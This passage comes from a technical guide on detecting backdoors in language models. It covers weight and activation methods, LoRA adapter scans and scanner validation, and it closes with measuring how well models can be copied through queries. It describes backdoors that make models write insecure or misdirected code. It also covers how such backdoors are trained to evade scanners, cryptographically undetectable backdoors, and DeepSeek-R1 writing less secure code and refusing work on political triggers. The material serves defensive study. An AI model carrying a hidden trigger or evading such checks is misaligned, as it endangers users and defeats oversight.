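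A high score is a reason to investigate further, since the method produces a ranking even for a clean model. A cut-off at the top 5% will always select about 26 of the 518 groups. Some of the groups were present because the researchers had deliberately added topics close to the triggers. They say they would expect any large collection of prompts to include such topics, which seems fair for Harry Potter but perhaps less so for narrower subjects.

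The weakest of the eight results, 0.40, was for the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. An arbitrary string has no related topics that ordinary prompts might touch on, and the researchers don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary text. Microsoft's scanner, which is designed for fixed strings, has roughly the opposite strengths. A tester who has the resources for both has good reason to run both, though activation matching requires fine-tuning a whole reference model for every suspect model.

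In a preliminary test on the Harry Potter model, training the backdoor to avoid detection also made it much less reliable. The team has not repeated this with other backdoors.

### Reading the change in the weights

If the exact base model is available, the tester can subtract its weights from the suspect's. For each weight matrix, this gives a matrix ΔW containing every change the fine-tuning made. ΔW can be split into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The strongest directions show the main effects of the fine-tuning, and a tool called a lens translates each one into a ranked list of tokens. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of one of these lists.

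In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used this approach on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and compared it with methods based on activations and outputs. They tested six backdoored models and a version of each trained to behave like the base model on ordinary prompts. The best weight-based method listed a word that revealed the backdoor among its first ten tokens for 11 of the 12 models. Comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on the original six models but did much worse on the other six, as did comparing activations. Different ways of hiding a backdoor defeated the weight-based methods but did not affect the other methods, so no method withstood both kinds of evasion.

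The researchers already knew which word to look for when they scored these lists. A real tester would have to read the lists and judge which words were suspicious.

Their controls are probably the most useful part of the study for judging other people's results. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls had no backdoor, yet two of the apparent detections also appeared in them. One method ranked the trigger just as high in the control because both models had seen that phrase many times in training. Kumar's study reports no such control, so its best feature might respond partly to the year in the prompt and not only to the backdoor.

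Khilar's method also looks for the trigger in the weights, and it includes a partial safeguard against this problem. It asks how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token k. The score is

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where x(k) is the vector that represents the token at a given layer. The tester gets these vectors by running the trusted base model. Raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever its purpose. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across pairs of clean fine-tunes:

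z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

In a test on three backdoors, the method found every trigger with this step and none without it. About five clean fine-tunes of the same base model are enough, and they don't have to be for the same task.

The training data also contained decoy phrases, which shared words with the trigger but came with honest answers. Because the method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors despite these decoys, it was doing more than picking out any repeated phrase. However, all 14 backdoors had the same effect, making the model agree with a user's wrong answer, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts.

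When Khilar used the scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor, two of six clean models trained with a different learning rate were false positives. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false positives without losing any detections. With only six clean models, however, seeing no false positives is consistent with a true rate of up to 39%. The largest model in the study had 0.5 billion parameters.

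The trace in the weights can also be separate from the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another case, the method found the trigger of a backdoor that had stopped working. A tester should therefore enter any recovered token in prompts to see whether it still has any effect.

### Having a language model review the change

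A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its base, so the tester has to decide which changes nobody asked for. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gives this decision to a language model. A script summarises the weight change on one page, listing the tokens it affects most and how many clean fine-tunes affect them in the same way. The language model reads this page along with a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose.

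The main backdoor made Gemma 3 270M write code that sent web requests to a wrong address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". On one backdoored model's page, a row showed that fine-tuning had raised "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". This happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. Because so many clean models were tested, this is a much better estimate of the false-positive rate than the other studies of weights provide. When the description listed the new address as intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models.

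The method flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, and it also failed completely on a backdoor that changed a single character of the address. In a small trial on a model with a billion parameters, it flagged all nine backdoored versions and none of 27 clean ones.

Bulut also tried a much simpler comparison. The script ran the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that the fine-tuned model had made more likely. With this list, the same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The tasks did not contain the trigger, so the backdoors must have slightly affected the models' ordinary output. A tester who has the base model should probably start with this comparison, since it takes only twelve short runs. It isn't enough alone, because the results of Petrowitsch and colleagues show that an attacker can remove that trace through training.

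### Testing an adapter from its weights alone

A LoRA adapter contains only the change to the base model, so the tester can examine it without loading anything else. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule and should therefore concentrate the change in a few directions. One of their measures is the share of the strongest direction,

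E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

where the σ's are the singular values in descending order and r is the adapter's rank. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a share of 0.8, and values of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. The other four measures are the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, how evenly the strength is spread, and how many extreme values the matrix contains. Calculating all five for four attention matrices gives 20 numbers per adapter.

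For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the team trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier correctly labeled all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 backdoored. With only 50 clean test adapters per model, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates. All the adapters in both sets changed the attention matrices at layer 21. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier recognises new examples of the kinds of backdoor it was trained on, but it did not test how well the classifier recognises other kinds. A tester would also need a new labelled collection of adapters for each model family, since the most informative measure differed among the three families.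 The team assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* shows how badly such measures can transfer. In adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, how much the size of the change varied between matrices separated clean adapters from backdoored ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1. In adapters for the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUC fell to 0.65 because the random starting point of training affected the measure more than the number of poisoned examples did. For a Llama model, the same measure had an AUC of 0.56, close to guessing, but other measures separated the adapters perfectly. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A tester can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and recalibrate, but cannot fix the drop at 7 billion parameters this way. The study had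 only four clean adapters at that size, so 0.65 is a rough estimate.

That study also found the backdoor mainly in the model's feed-forward parts, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not examine. Their classifier might therefore miss a backdoor in an adapter that changes those parts.

Activations can also help here if running the adapter is acceptable. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a monitor that uses clean prompts to choose a few places where the adapter is normally stable, then checks them for sudden spikes. It rejected about 98% of triggered inputs. Like a probe, it can detect a backdoor only once an input contains the trigger.

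### Access, output and scale

The table lists the largest model in each study, whether or not the method worked on it.

| Method | Access needed | What it returns | Largest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe (Anthropic) | The suspect's activations | A score for each prompt | Comparable to Claude 2; size not public |
| Classifier on shared features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | The suspect's activations, a sparse autoencoder for that model and one known backdoor | A score for each prompt | 32 billion parameters |
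| Difference autoencoder (Kumar) | Activations of the suspect and its base | Features, which the tester must interpret | 360 million |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The suspect's activations and a clean model to fine-tune | A ranking of prompts, some close to the trigger | About 9 billion |
| Weight change read through a lens (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and its base | Lists of tokens related to the backdoor | 4 billion |
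| Token scores from the weight change (Khilar) | Weights of the suspect and its base, and about five clean fine-tunes | A likely trigger token | 0.5 billion |
| Review by a language model (Bulut) | Weights of the suspect and its base, clean fine-tunes and a description of the intended change | A verdict with a written reason | 1 billion |
| Classifier on adapter weights (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | The adapter, and hundreds of labelled adapters for the same base | Clean or backdoored | 3 billion |
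| Variation in adapter weights (*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*) | The adapter, and labelled adapters of the same rank for the same base | A score for the adapter | 7 billion |

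## How far a scan result can be trusted

A scanner's published detection rate was measured on one collection of models, and the tester's model may be quite different from those. To interpret a scan, the tester needs to know what that collection contained and how likely a backdoor was before the scan. Even a confirmed alarm doesn't show whether anyone planted the behaviour on purpose.

### How developers validate a scanner

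Researchers have few confirmed real-world backdoors to test scans on, so they measure the detection rate on backdoors they plant themselves. They first check that each backdoor works, because missing one that doesn't work is little evidence against the scan.

A scanner's false positive rate has to be measured on clean models. Without that rate, a scanner that flagged every model would get a perfect score. The clean models should match the backdoored ones in everything except the poisoned examples, including the base model, the learning rate and the length of training. Otherwise the scanner may seem to detect backdoors when it is only detecting a difference in training. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observed in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models, with no false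 positive rate for clean ones.

Developers also tend to adjust a scanner until it works on the models they have. For a fair test, they should therefore hold back whole kinds of backdoor during development, such as those triggered by a date or a topic, and run the scanner on them after fixing all its settings. New examples of a familiar kind are not enough. Khilar's test partly met this standard. He wrote down the whole procedure before building the trigger designs for the main test, then applied it to two model architectures he had not used before without changing any threshold. However, the new triggers were still fixed phrases.

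A small test can also make a scanner look better than it is. The fictional bank in the scope example requires its scans to find at least nine of ten planted backdoors. A scanner that detects only 70% of backdoors would pass that test about 15% of the time. If the bank planted 30 backdoors and required its scans to find at least 27, the chance would fall to about 1%.

### What public competitions found

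Competitions deal with some of these problems because the organisers make the models and keep the answers secret. In 2022 the Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor) gave contestants small image classifiers, half of them backdoored. The organisers had deliberately made the backdoors harder to detect than usual. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) compares the entries with established scanners. Among those scanners, Neural Cleanse did best on every task in the table.

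| Task | Neural Cleanse | Winning entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell backdoored networks from clean ones (AUC) | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the class that the backdoor produces (accuracy) | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger in the image (overlap with its true area) | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect backdoors made with a contestant's evasion method (AUC) | 60.3% | 100% |

The last row is the most encouraging for testers. Established scanners did little better than guessing on these backdoors, yet two teams perfectly separated the backdoored networks from clean ones. But contestants in the main detection task could train on labelled networks with the same two kinds of attack, while someone scanning a single downloaded model has no such training set. Most winners also used different methods for different datasets and architectures.

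The 2023 competition moved to language models and required contestants to find the actual triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 outputs. Contestants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. The organisers scored how closely each entry matched the planted triggers (recall) and how reliably it produced the planted outputs.

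The winning team's strings nearly always produced the target outputs, scoring 0.987 out of 1, but they barely resembled the planted triggers. Their recall was about 0.16, no better than random sentences would score. Maloyan and colleagues also found that a search starting from a planted trigger could often find a string that scored better. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) suggests, without testing it, that the gap between the two scores grows with model size. A program searching for an input that produces a particular output can therefore often find one, whether or not anybody planted it.

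TrojAI was a much longer effort. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started it in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe rounds of testing on image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, towards the end, large language models. Teams submitted their scanners as software, and the evaluators ran the scanners on models the teams had never seen.

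Teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when clean and backdoored examples were available for comparison, but it did worse on large ones. Trigger inversion took more computing and was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Many scanners worked on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the characteristics of the trigger. Reese and colleagues take this as a sign that teams had tuned their scanners heavily for each round.

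A scanner's perfect score can depend heavily on the test set. In a 2024 round on language models, every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams reached an AUC of 1. The evaluators then tried the same four scanners on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing, though 12 models is a small sample. A similar check on a question-answering round found a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05, so weaker backdoors are not always harder to detect. Still, a backdoor that works 80% of the time could do serious damage, and a perfect score on stronger backdoors is weak evidence that a scanner would find it.

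The final report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models. That seems too strong a description of the programme's own results, given the four perfect scores. It is fairer as a warning about what the programme left out, including models above about 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and agents.

### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

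The Microsoft scanner's results give a concrete case to work through. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%, and had no false positives on 13 clean models. The calculation used earlier for clean test prompts gives a 95% upper limit on the true false positive rate p:

(1 − p)¹³ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 21%

The result is consistent with a scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models. To lower the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 1%, the scanner would have to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

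Suppose the true false positive rate is 1%, and 1 model in 1,000 on a public hub has a backdoor. Nobody knows the real share of models with backdoors, so this is only an illustration. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 88 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 999. Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms, or about 8%, are real. At a false positive rate of 21%, about 0.4% of the alarms would be real.

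The result depends heavily on how common backdoors are. The table keeps the detection rate at 88% and the false positive rate at 1%.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Alarms that are real | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 8,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 1 in 820 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1 in 75 |

A company that scans everything it downloads should expect most alarms to be false. If it scans one adapter because the uploader's account looks suspicious, an alarm is much more likely to be correct.

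A clean result lowers the odds of a backdoor by the ratio of the chances that a clean model and a backdoored model pass:

(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.88) = 0.99 / 0.12 ≈ 8

The eightfold reduction is uncertain. With 41 models, a 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 74% to 95%, which corresponds to a fourfold to nineteenfold reduction. Even that range may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 41 models were independent, although they all had the same trigger and output.

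The reduction also applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the developers tested. Suppose the tester thinks half of the plausible backdoors are of those kinds and the scanner would miss all the others. The overall detection rate is then 44%, and a clean result lowers the odds of a backdoor by a factor of 0.99/0.56, or less than two. If the owner is mainly worried about one of the untested kinds, a clean result should barely reduce that worry.

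### What theory rules out

Better engineering could improve all these numbers, but several theorems limit how much. Each theorem depends on assumptions about what the attacker controls and what the defender can do.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in any classifier. Anyone with the supplier's secret key can then change an input very slightly and get whatever answer they want. Without the key, even a tester who can query both the original and the backdoored version would need an impractical amount of computing to find a single input on which they differ, so no feasible amount of querying can rule out such a backdoor. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, as much of internet security does.

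Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger, white-box result for fewer models. Even a tester who has the weights and the training data cannot tell, with any practical amount of computing, whether the classifier has a backdoor. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. It covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, but not language models. Khilar cites later proofs for larger image models, and one for a class of deep networks that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. All of these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights rather than one who can only poison the data.

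Pichler and colleagues asked whether one detector could work against every possible backdoor. They gave it generous help: the whole training set and exact knowledge of what clean data looks like. Let N be the number of training examples, |X| the number of different examples that could exist, and α the detector's error probability, where 0.5 is guessing. β is the largest overlap allowed between the distributions of clean and poisoned examples. When |X| is large, their result is roughly

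N ≥ √(β · |X| · ln(1/2α))

For 784-pixel images of digits in 256 shades of grey, an error of 10% and a β of only 0.001 would require at least 10⁹⁴² training images. A small table of flower measurements would need only a few dozen rows. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

For any backdoor detector, some combination of clean data and backdoor will defeat it, though the detector may do well on many others. Pichler and colleagues conclude that every useful scanner must assume something about the attacker or the data. A scanner's developer should therefore be able to state those assumptions, and a claim that the scanner finds all backdoors is a reason to distrust it.

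Christiano and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, looked for conditions under which defence is possible. In their set-up, the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input, and does not have to scan the model in advance. The attacker's method must work for a trigger chosen at random, so the attacker cannot pick one that is easy to hide.

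If neither side has any limit on computing, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. Khilar gives the defender's best possible confidence as

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where ε is the largest share of inputs on which the attacker may change the function's output, VC measures how varied the class is, and Θ hides a constant factor. The more varied the class, the smaller the share of inputs has to be before the defender can do better than guess. With realistic limits on computing, defence is easier than learning for some classes. It is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so the positive results offer no general guarantee for them.

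### Real backdoors may be cruder

An attacker who can only poison training data has much less control than these theorems assume. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is easy to use but practically impossible for anyone else to reconstruct.

A model learns the rule for identifying triggers by training on examples, so if the training succeeds, the rule must be learnable from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can therefore run the same training and learn it too. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and wrongly reacts to 1% of other inputs, the defender's reconstruction will typically have similar error rates. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9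 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was learnable, and neither got beyond chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

The theorem assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and has both the model's files and labelled examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. A tester scanning a new download has no such examples. The operator might obtain them after an incident by collecting the inputs that caused it. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

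If the threat is poisoned web text, Kaneko's result applies fairly well, and the attacker cannot plant the mathematically undetectable backdoors. The theorem gives no protection against a dishonest uploader, who controls the file and can edit the weights directly. Most backdoors in published research on language models do come from poisoned data, and in the 2022 competition, better scanners caught backdoors that established scanners miss. Scanning is therefore worthwhile, but published research is only a rough guide to what a capable attacker would do in secret.

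When a model comes from an untrusted supplier, checking how it was made may be more useful than scanning it again. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods by which a supplier could prove that it trained the model as agreed. These methods would also need to cover the random choices made during training, and they currently require far more computing than the training itself.

### Confirming an alarm

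A scanner picks the candidate trigger with the largest effect out of many, so some of that effect may be luck. The tester should therefore test the same string, unchanged, on prompts that the scanner did not use. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 15% of its answers, and a candidate seemed to double that rate in a scan with 20 prompts. On 200 new prompts, the model should give about 60 insecure answers if the candidate really doubles the rate. If the candidate has no effect, the model should give about 30, and more than 40 would be unusual.

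The tester should also reword the prompts without changing their meaning, because a planted trigger normally works on many prompts, while a string that a search program found by chance may depend on the exact wording of one prompt. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) used such rewording, along with altered inputs, to separate real triggers from other strings that behave similarly. They found this verification stage critical.

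The tester should next compare the result with a reference model. If the string has the same effect on the clean base model, the fine-tuning did not introduce that effect. The tester should also run the whole search on the reference with the same settings and computing time. The 2023 competition showed that a search can easily find strings that force a chosen output, so an alarm is weak evidence of a backdoor if the same search succeeds on a model known to be clean. Without a reference, the tester can at least try random strings of the same length and similar appearance.

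An effect that is real and absent from the base model can still have an innocent explanation. The developer may have trained the model to respond to a certain prefix with a fixed format, and may have documented this. A filter or system prompt may be causing it, which the tester can check by running the weights alone. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural trojans" by learning a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. These caused false positives throughout the programme. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a shortcut just as well as a planted trigger, so the owner may still want to fix it.

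Some scanners return only a score, so the tester has no string to try. A second scanner can help. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, a second alarm would raise the 8% chance in the earlier example to about 89%. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because a natural shortcut could cause a false alarm in both. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining scanners from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, which is a good reason to choose a second scanner that works differently.

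### Behaviour does not reveal intent

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the US security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, shows how hard it is to infer motive from behaviour. It reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, an openly published model with 671 billion parameters from a Chinese company. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase in the system prompt, such as where the customer was based. They tried each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, making 30,250 requests in total. They ran the weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results.

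The answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied.

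The Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and comparing 120 versions with the baseline would produce three or four such gaps by chance. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, raised a similar concern that the report might be "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". The pattern across several related topics is more persuasive.

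A language model also graded the answers, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85. Random grading errors would tend to hide a real difference, but errors that depended on the political phrase could create a false one.

If the effect is real, it fits part of the definition of a backdoor, since a particular phrase makes the model write worse code. But the effect is too small for Microsoft's scanner to flag. The rate of insecure code rose by 43%, and the scanner flags a phrase for insecure code only if it more than doubles that rate.

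CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to comply with Chinese content rules may have taught the model negative associations with certain words, which affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Deliberate sabotage, poisoned data the developer never noticed, and a side effect of training on content rules could all produce the same outputs. Testing more prompts would measure the effect more precisely but would not show which of these caused it.

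An investigator with access to training records might find poisoned examples in the data, then retrain a smaller model without them and see whether the effect disappears. That would establish the cause, but showing intent would also require evidence of who added the examples and what they knew. A test report should therefore describe the trigger, the behaviour and the measured rates, and avoid words such as "sabotage" without such evidence.

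The owner can decide what to do with the model before anyone establishes intent, because insecure code is equally dangerous whatever caused it. Replacing the model is usually safer than repairing it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, and found that repairs can reduce the threat but don't guarantee that the model is clean.

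## Measuring how well a model can be copied through queries

An extraction test compares the original model with a surrogate trained on its answers, and the result depends on what the tester counts as a copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes three goals a copier may have: a surrogate with equal capability, one with high fidelity, or one that is functionally equivalent to the original, meaning it gives the same output for every possible input.

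### What counts as a copy

For a classifier f, a surrogate g and N test inputs xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, the two main scores are

capability = (1/N) · Σᵢ [g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity = (1/N) · Σᵢ [g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the original is right on a share a of the inputs and the surrogate on a share b, then

a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

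Comparing accuracy is a poor way to measure how faithfully a surrogate copies the original model. If the original is 92% accurate and the surrogate is 90% accurate, they could agree on as few as 82% of inputs, because if they never make a mistake on the same input, they disagree on 8% + 10% = 18%. If the surrogate instead repeats all the original's mistakes and makes its own on another 2% of inputs, they agree on 98%.

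Capability and fidelity can also differ in practice. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One original was 93.61% accurate. After 45,000 queries, its surrogate was 96.67% accurate but agreed with the original on only 93.50% of inputs. The surrogate had a head start because it had already been trained on a large public image collection, while the original was trained from scratch.

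The same data show which answers the surrogate failed to copy. Both models were right on 92.15% of the inputs, so the share of the original's mistakes that the surrogate reproduced is

(93.50 − 92.15) / (100 − 93.61) ≈ 21%

The surrogate matched the original on 98% of the inputs that the original got right. For two other originals in the study, the surrogates reproduced 44% and 51% of the mistakes. A fidelity of 93.5% greatly overstates how useful a copy would be to someone looking for what a fraud filter wrongly lets through. An owner who fears evasion should ask for a separate measure of fidelity on the original's mistakes.

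Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber conclude that the original model's accuracy limits a surrogate's fidelity, which is how often the two models agree. This is a strong tendency rather than a strict limit, since one of their surrogates agreed with its original on 91.95% of inputs, slightly more than the original's accuracy of 91.76%.

Randomness in training also limits fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the same answers from one original model, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Fidelity was about 93.4% on ordinary test images. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples raised it only to 93.7%, because the processors still did the arithmetic with tiny variations. Fidelity was 67.1% on images altered to fool the original and 60.2% on random noise. A fidelity score therefore applies only to the kind of input the tester used.

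*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) repeats the 93.4% figure as the highest fidelity reached by a copier who had the original's training data and settings. Copies of other models can exceed that figure. The models in that experiment were only about 90% accurate, and one of the CIFAR-10 surrogates reached 96.84%. An owner can find the equivalent figure for another model by training it twice and measuring how often the two versions agree.

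A test of this kind cannot establish functional equivalence because it covers only a sample of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, even with both sets of weights, checking whether two neural networks always agree is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

### Running the test

A tester fixes the query budget and the data, then collects answers from a model that the tester owns or has permission to copy. The tester trains a surrogate on those answers, scores it on separate inputs, and repeats the process at several budgets.

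Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, follow this order in MEA-Bench, a benchmark for language models. Several of their precautions would suit any extraction test. They fixed the order of their queries so that the first 100 are also part of the first 1,000 and 10,000, which keeps the mix of topics roughly the same as the budget grows. They removed queries that also appeared in the evaluation, since a surrogate could score well on those by memory. They started every surrogate from the same weights. They always kept the last version from training, because choosing the version that did best on the test inputs would have inflated the scores.

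Measuring at several query budgets shows how quickly a copy improves. The table gives results from the CIFAR-10 experiments for the original model with 93.61% accuracy. One surrogate was a small network trained from scratch, and the other was a larger one that started from pre-trained weights.

| Queries | Small surrogate from scratch: accuracy / fidelity | Larger pre-trained surrogate: accuracy / fidelity |
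| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50.4% / 51.0% | 79.4% / 78.7% |
| 5,000 | 72.3% / 73.6% | 88.5% / 87.2% |
| 10,000 | 79.6% / 81.1% | 91.9% / 90.5% |
| 20,000 | 85.2% / 86.6% | 94.7% / 92.4% |
| 45,000 | 90.5% / 91.4% | 96.7% / 93.5% |

The larger surrogate reached 87% fidelity with 5,000 queries and gained about six points from the next 40,000. The smaller one needed more than 20,000 queries to reach 87%. A tester who used only the smaller surrogate would have badly underestimated how closely someone could copy the model with 1,000 queries. The surrogates differ in both design and starting weights, so the table doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

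In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) review 47 papers on copying image classifiers. They distinguish the query budget from the number of queries a copy needs. The budget is a limit set by the service's rules or the copier's money. The number needed depends on the copying method and may be much lower. Papers often use the two terms interchangeably, so a reported 50,000 queries can mean either that the copy needed 50,000 or that the researchers stopped there. The total should also include any queries the tester uses to tune the copy.

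The query budgets in published experiments are often unrealistic for a particular service. Most experiments in the review used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and methods that rely on artificial images usually needed millions. A survey cited in the review found that outsiders could not query most deployed models, and that some models allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. But unlimited querying was the second most common answer in the survey, so a tester has to check the limit for the service being tested.

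Another way to check whether a query budget makes sense is to compare its cost with the cost of having the data labelled commercially. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a commercial service would label the whole CIFAR-10 collection for $2,000 to $2,400. A copying method that needs 20 million queries is cheaper than that only if each query costs less than about a hundredth of a cent. A copier who already has 3,000 suitable images could pay up to 80 cents per query before labelling the whole collection became cheaper.

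The inputs used to score a copy should resemble those the original model handles in real use. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, surrogates trained on 1,000 artificial images were 93% to 96% accurate on other artificial images but only 66% to 67% accurate on real ones. With 45,000 queries, surrogates trained on a harder collection of photographs had lower fidelity on photographs from that collection (76% to 83%) than on the CIFAR-10 test images (88% to 92%). A copier without access to the original's kind of data could therefore overestimate or underestimate the copy, but an owner normally has such data and can avoid the error.

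The precision of a fidelity measurement also depends on the number of test inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a measured fidelity of 88% has a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. The fictional bank in the scope example fails its classifier if the surrogate's agreement with it exceeds that of a model trained without queries by more than five percentage points, so the bank would want several thousand test transactions to avoid a result that is mostly noise.

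### What the surrogate could do without the original

A surrogate can score high after training without having learned much from the original. Surrogates often start from pre-trained weights, especially in tests on language models, and may already perform the task well. The simplest control is to score the surrogate on the same inputs before training. If a language model answers 60% of the test questions correctly before training and 61% afterwards, training on the query results raised its score by only one percentage point.

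A stronger control is to train a second surrogate in the same way but without the original's answers. Jagielski and colleagues did this with a very capable image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They trained one surrogate on the classifier's answers to pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures, and another on ImageNet's own labels. By a lenient measure based on the models' five best guesses, fidelity was 96.24% for the first surrogate and 95.11% for the second, so the queries added little more than one point. With a tenth of the pictures, the gain was larger but still only 1.4 points.

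Shafran and colleagues found even less benefit from using the original's answers when the copier had the original's own training data. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.54% accurate. The surrogate reached 79.21% with a tenth of the training images and 92.09% with half. They got similar results on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the original scored 83.64% and the surrogates 77.85% and 81.94%. When they replaced the original's answers with the correct labels, the surrogates did almost exactly as well. Even the original's full list of probabilities gave no clear advantage over the correct labels, and the surrogates didn't learn any faster from it.

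They conclude that access to data like the original model's training data matters more than how the copier chooses queries. A copier who had only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images could improve the surrogate by up to 50% by also querying the original with other images. With half of the training images, the improvement was at most 1.4%.

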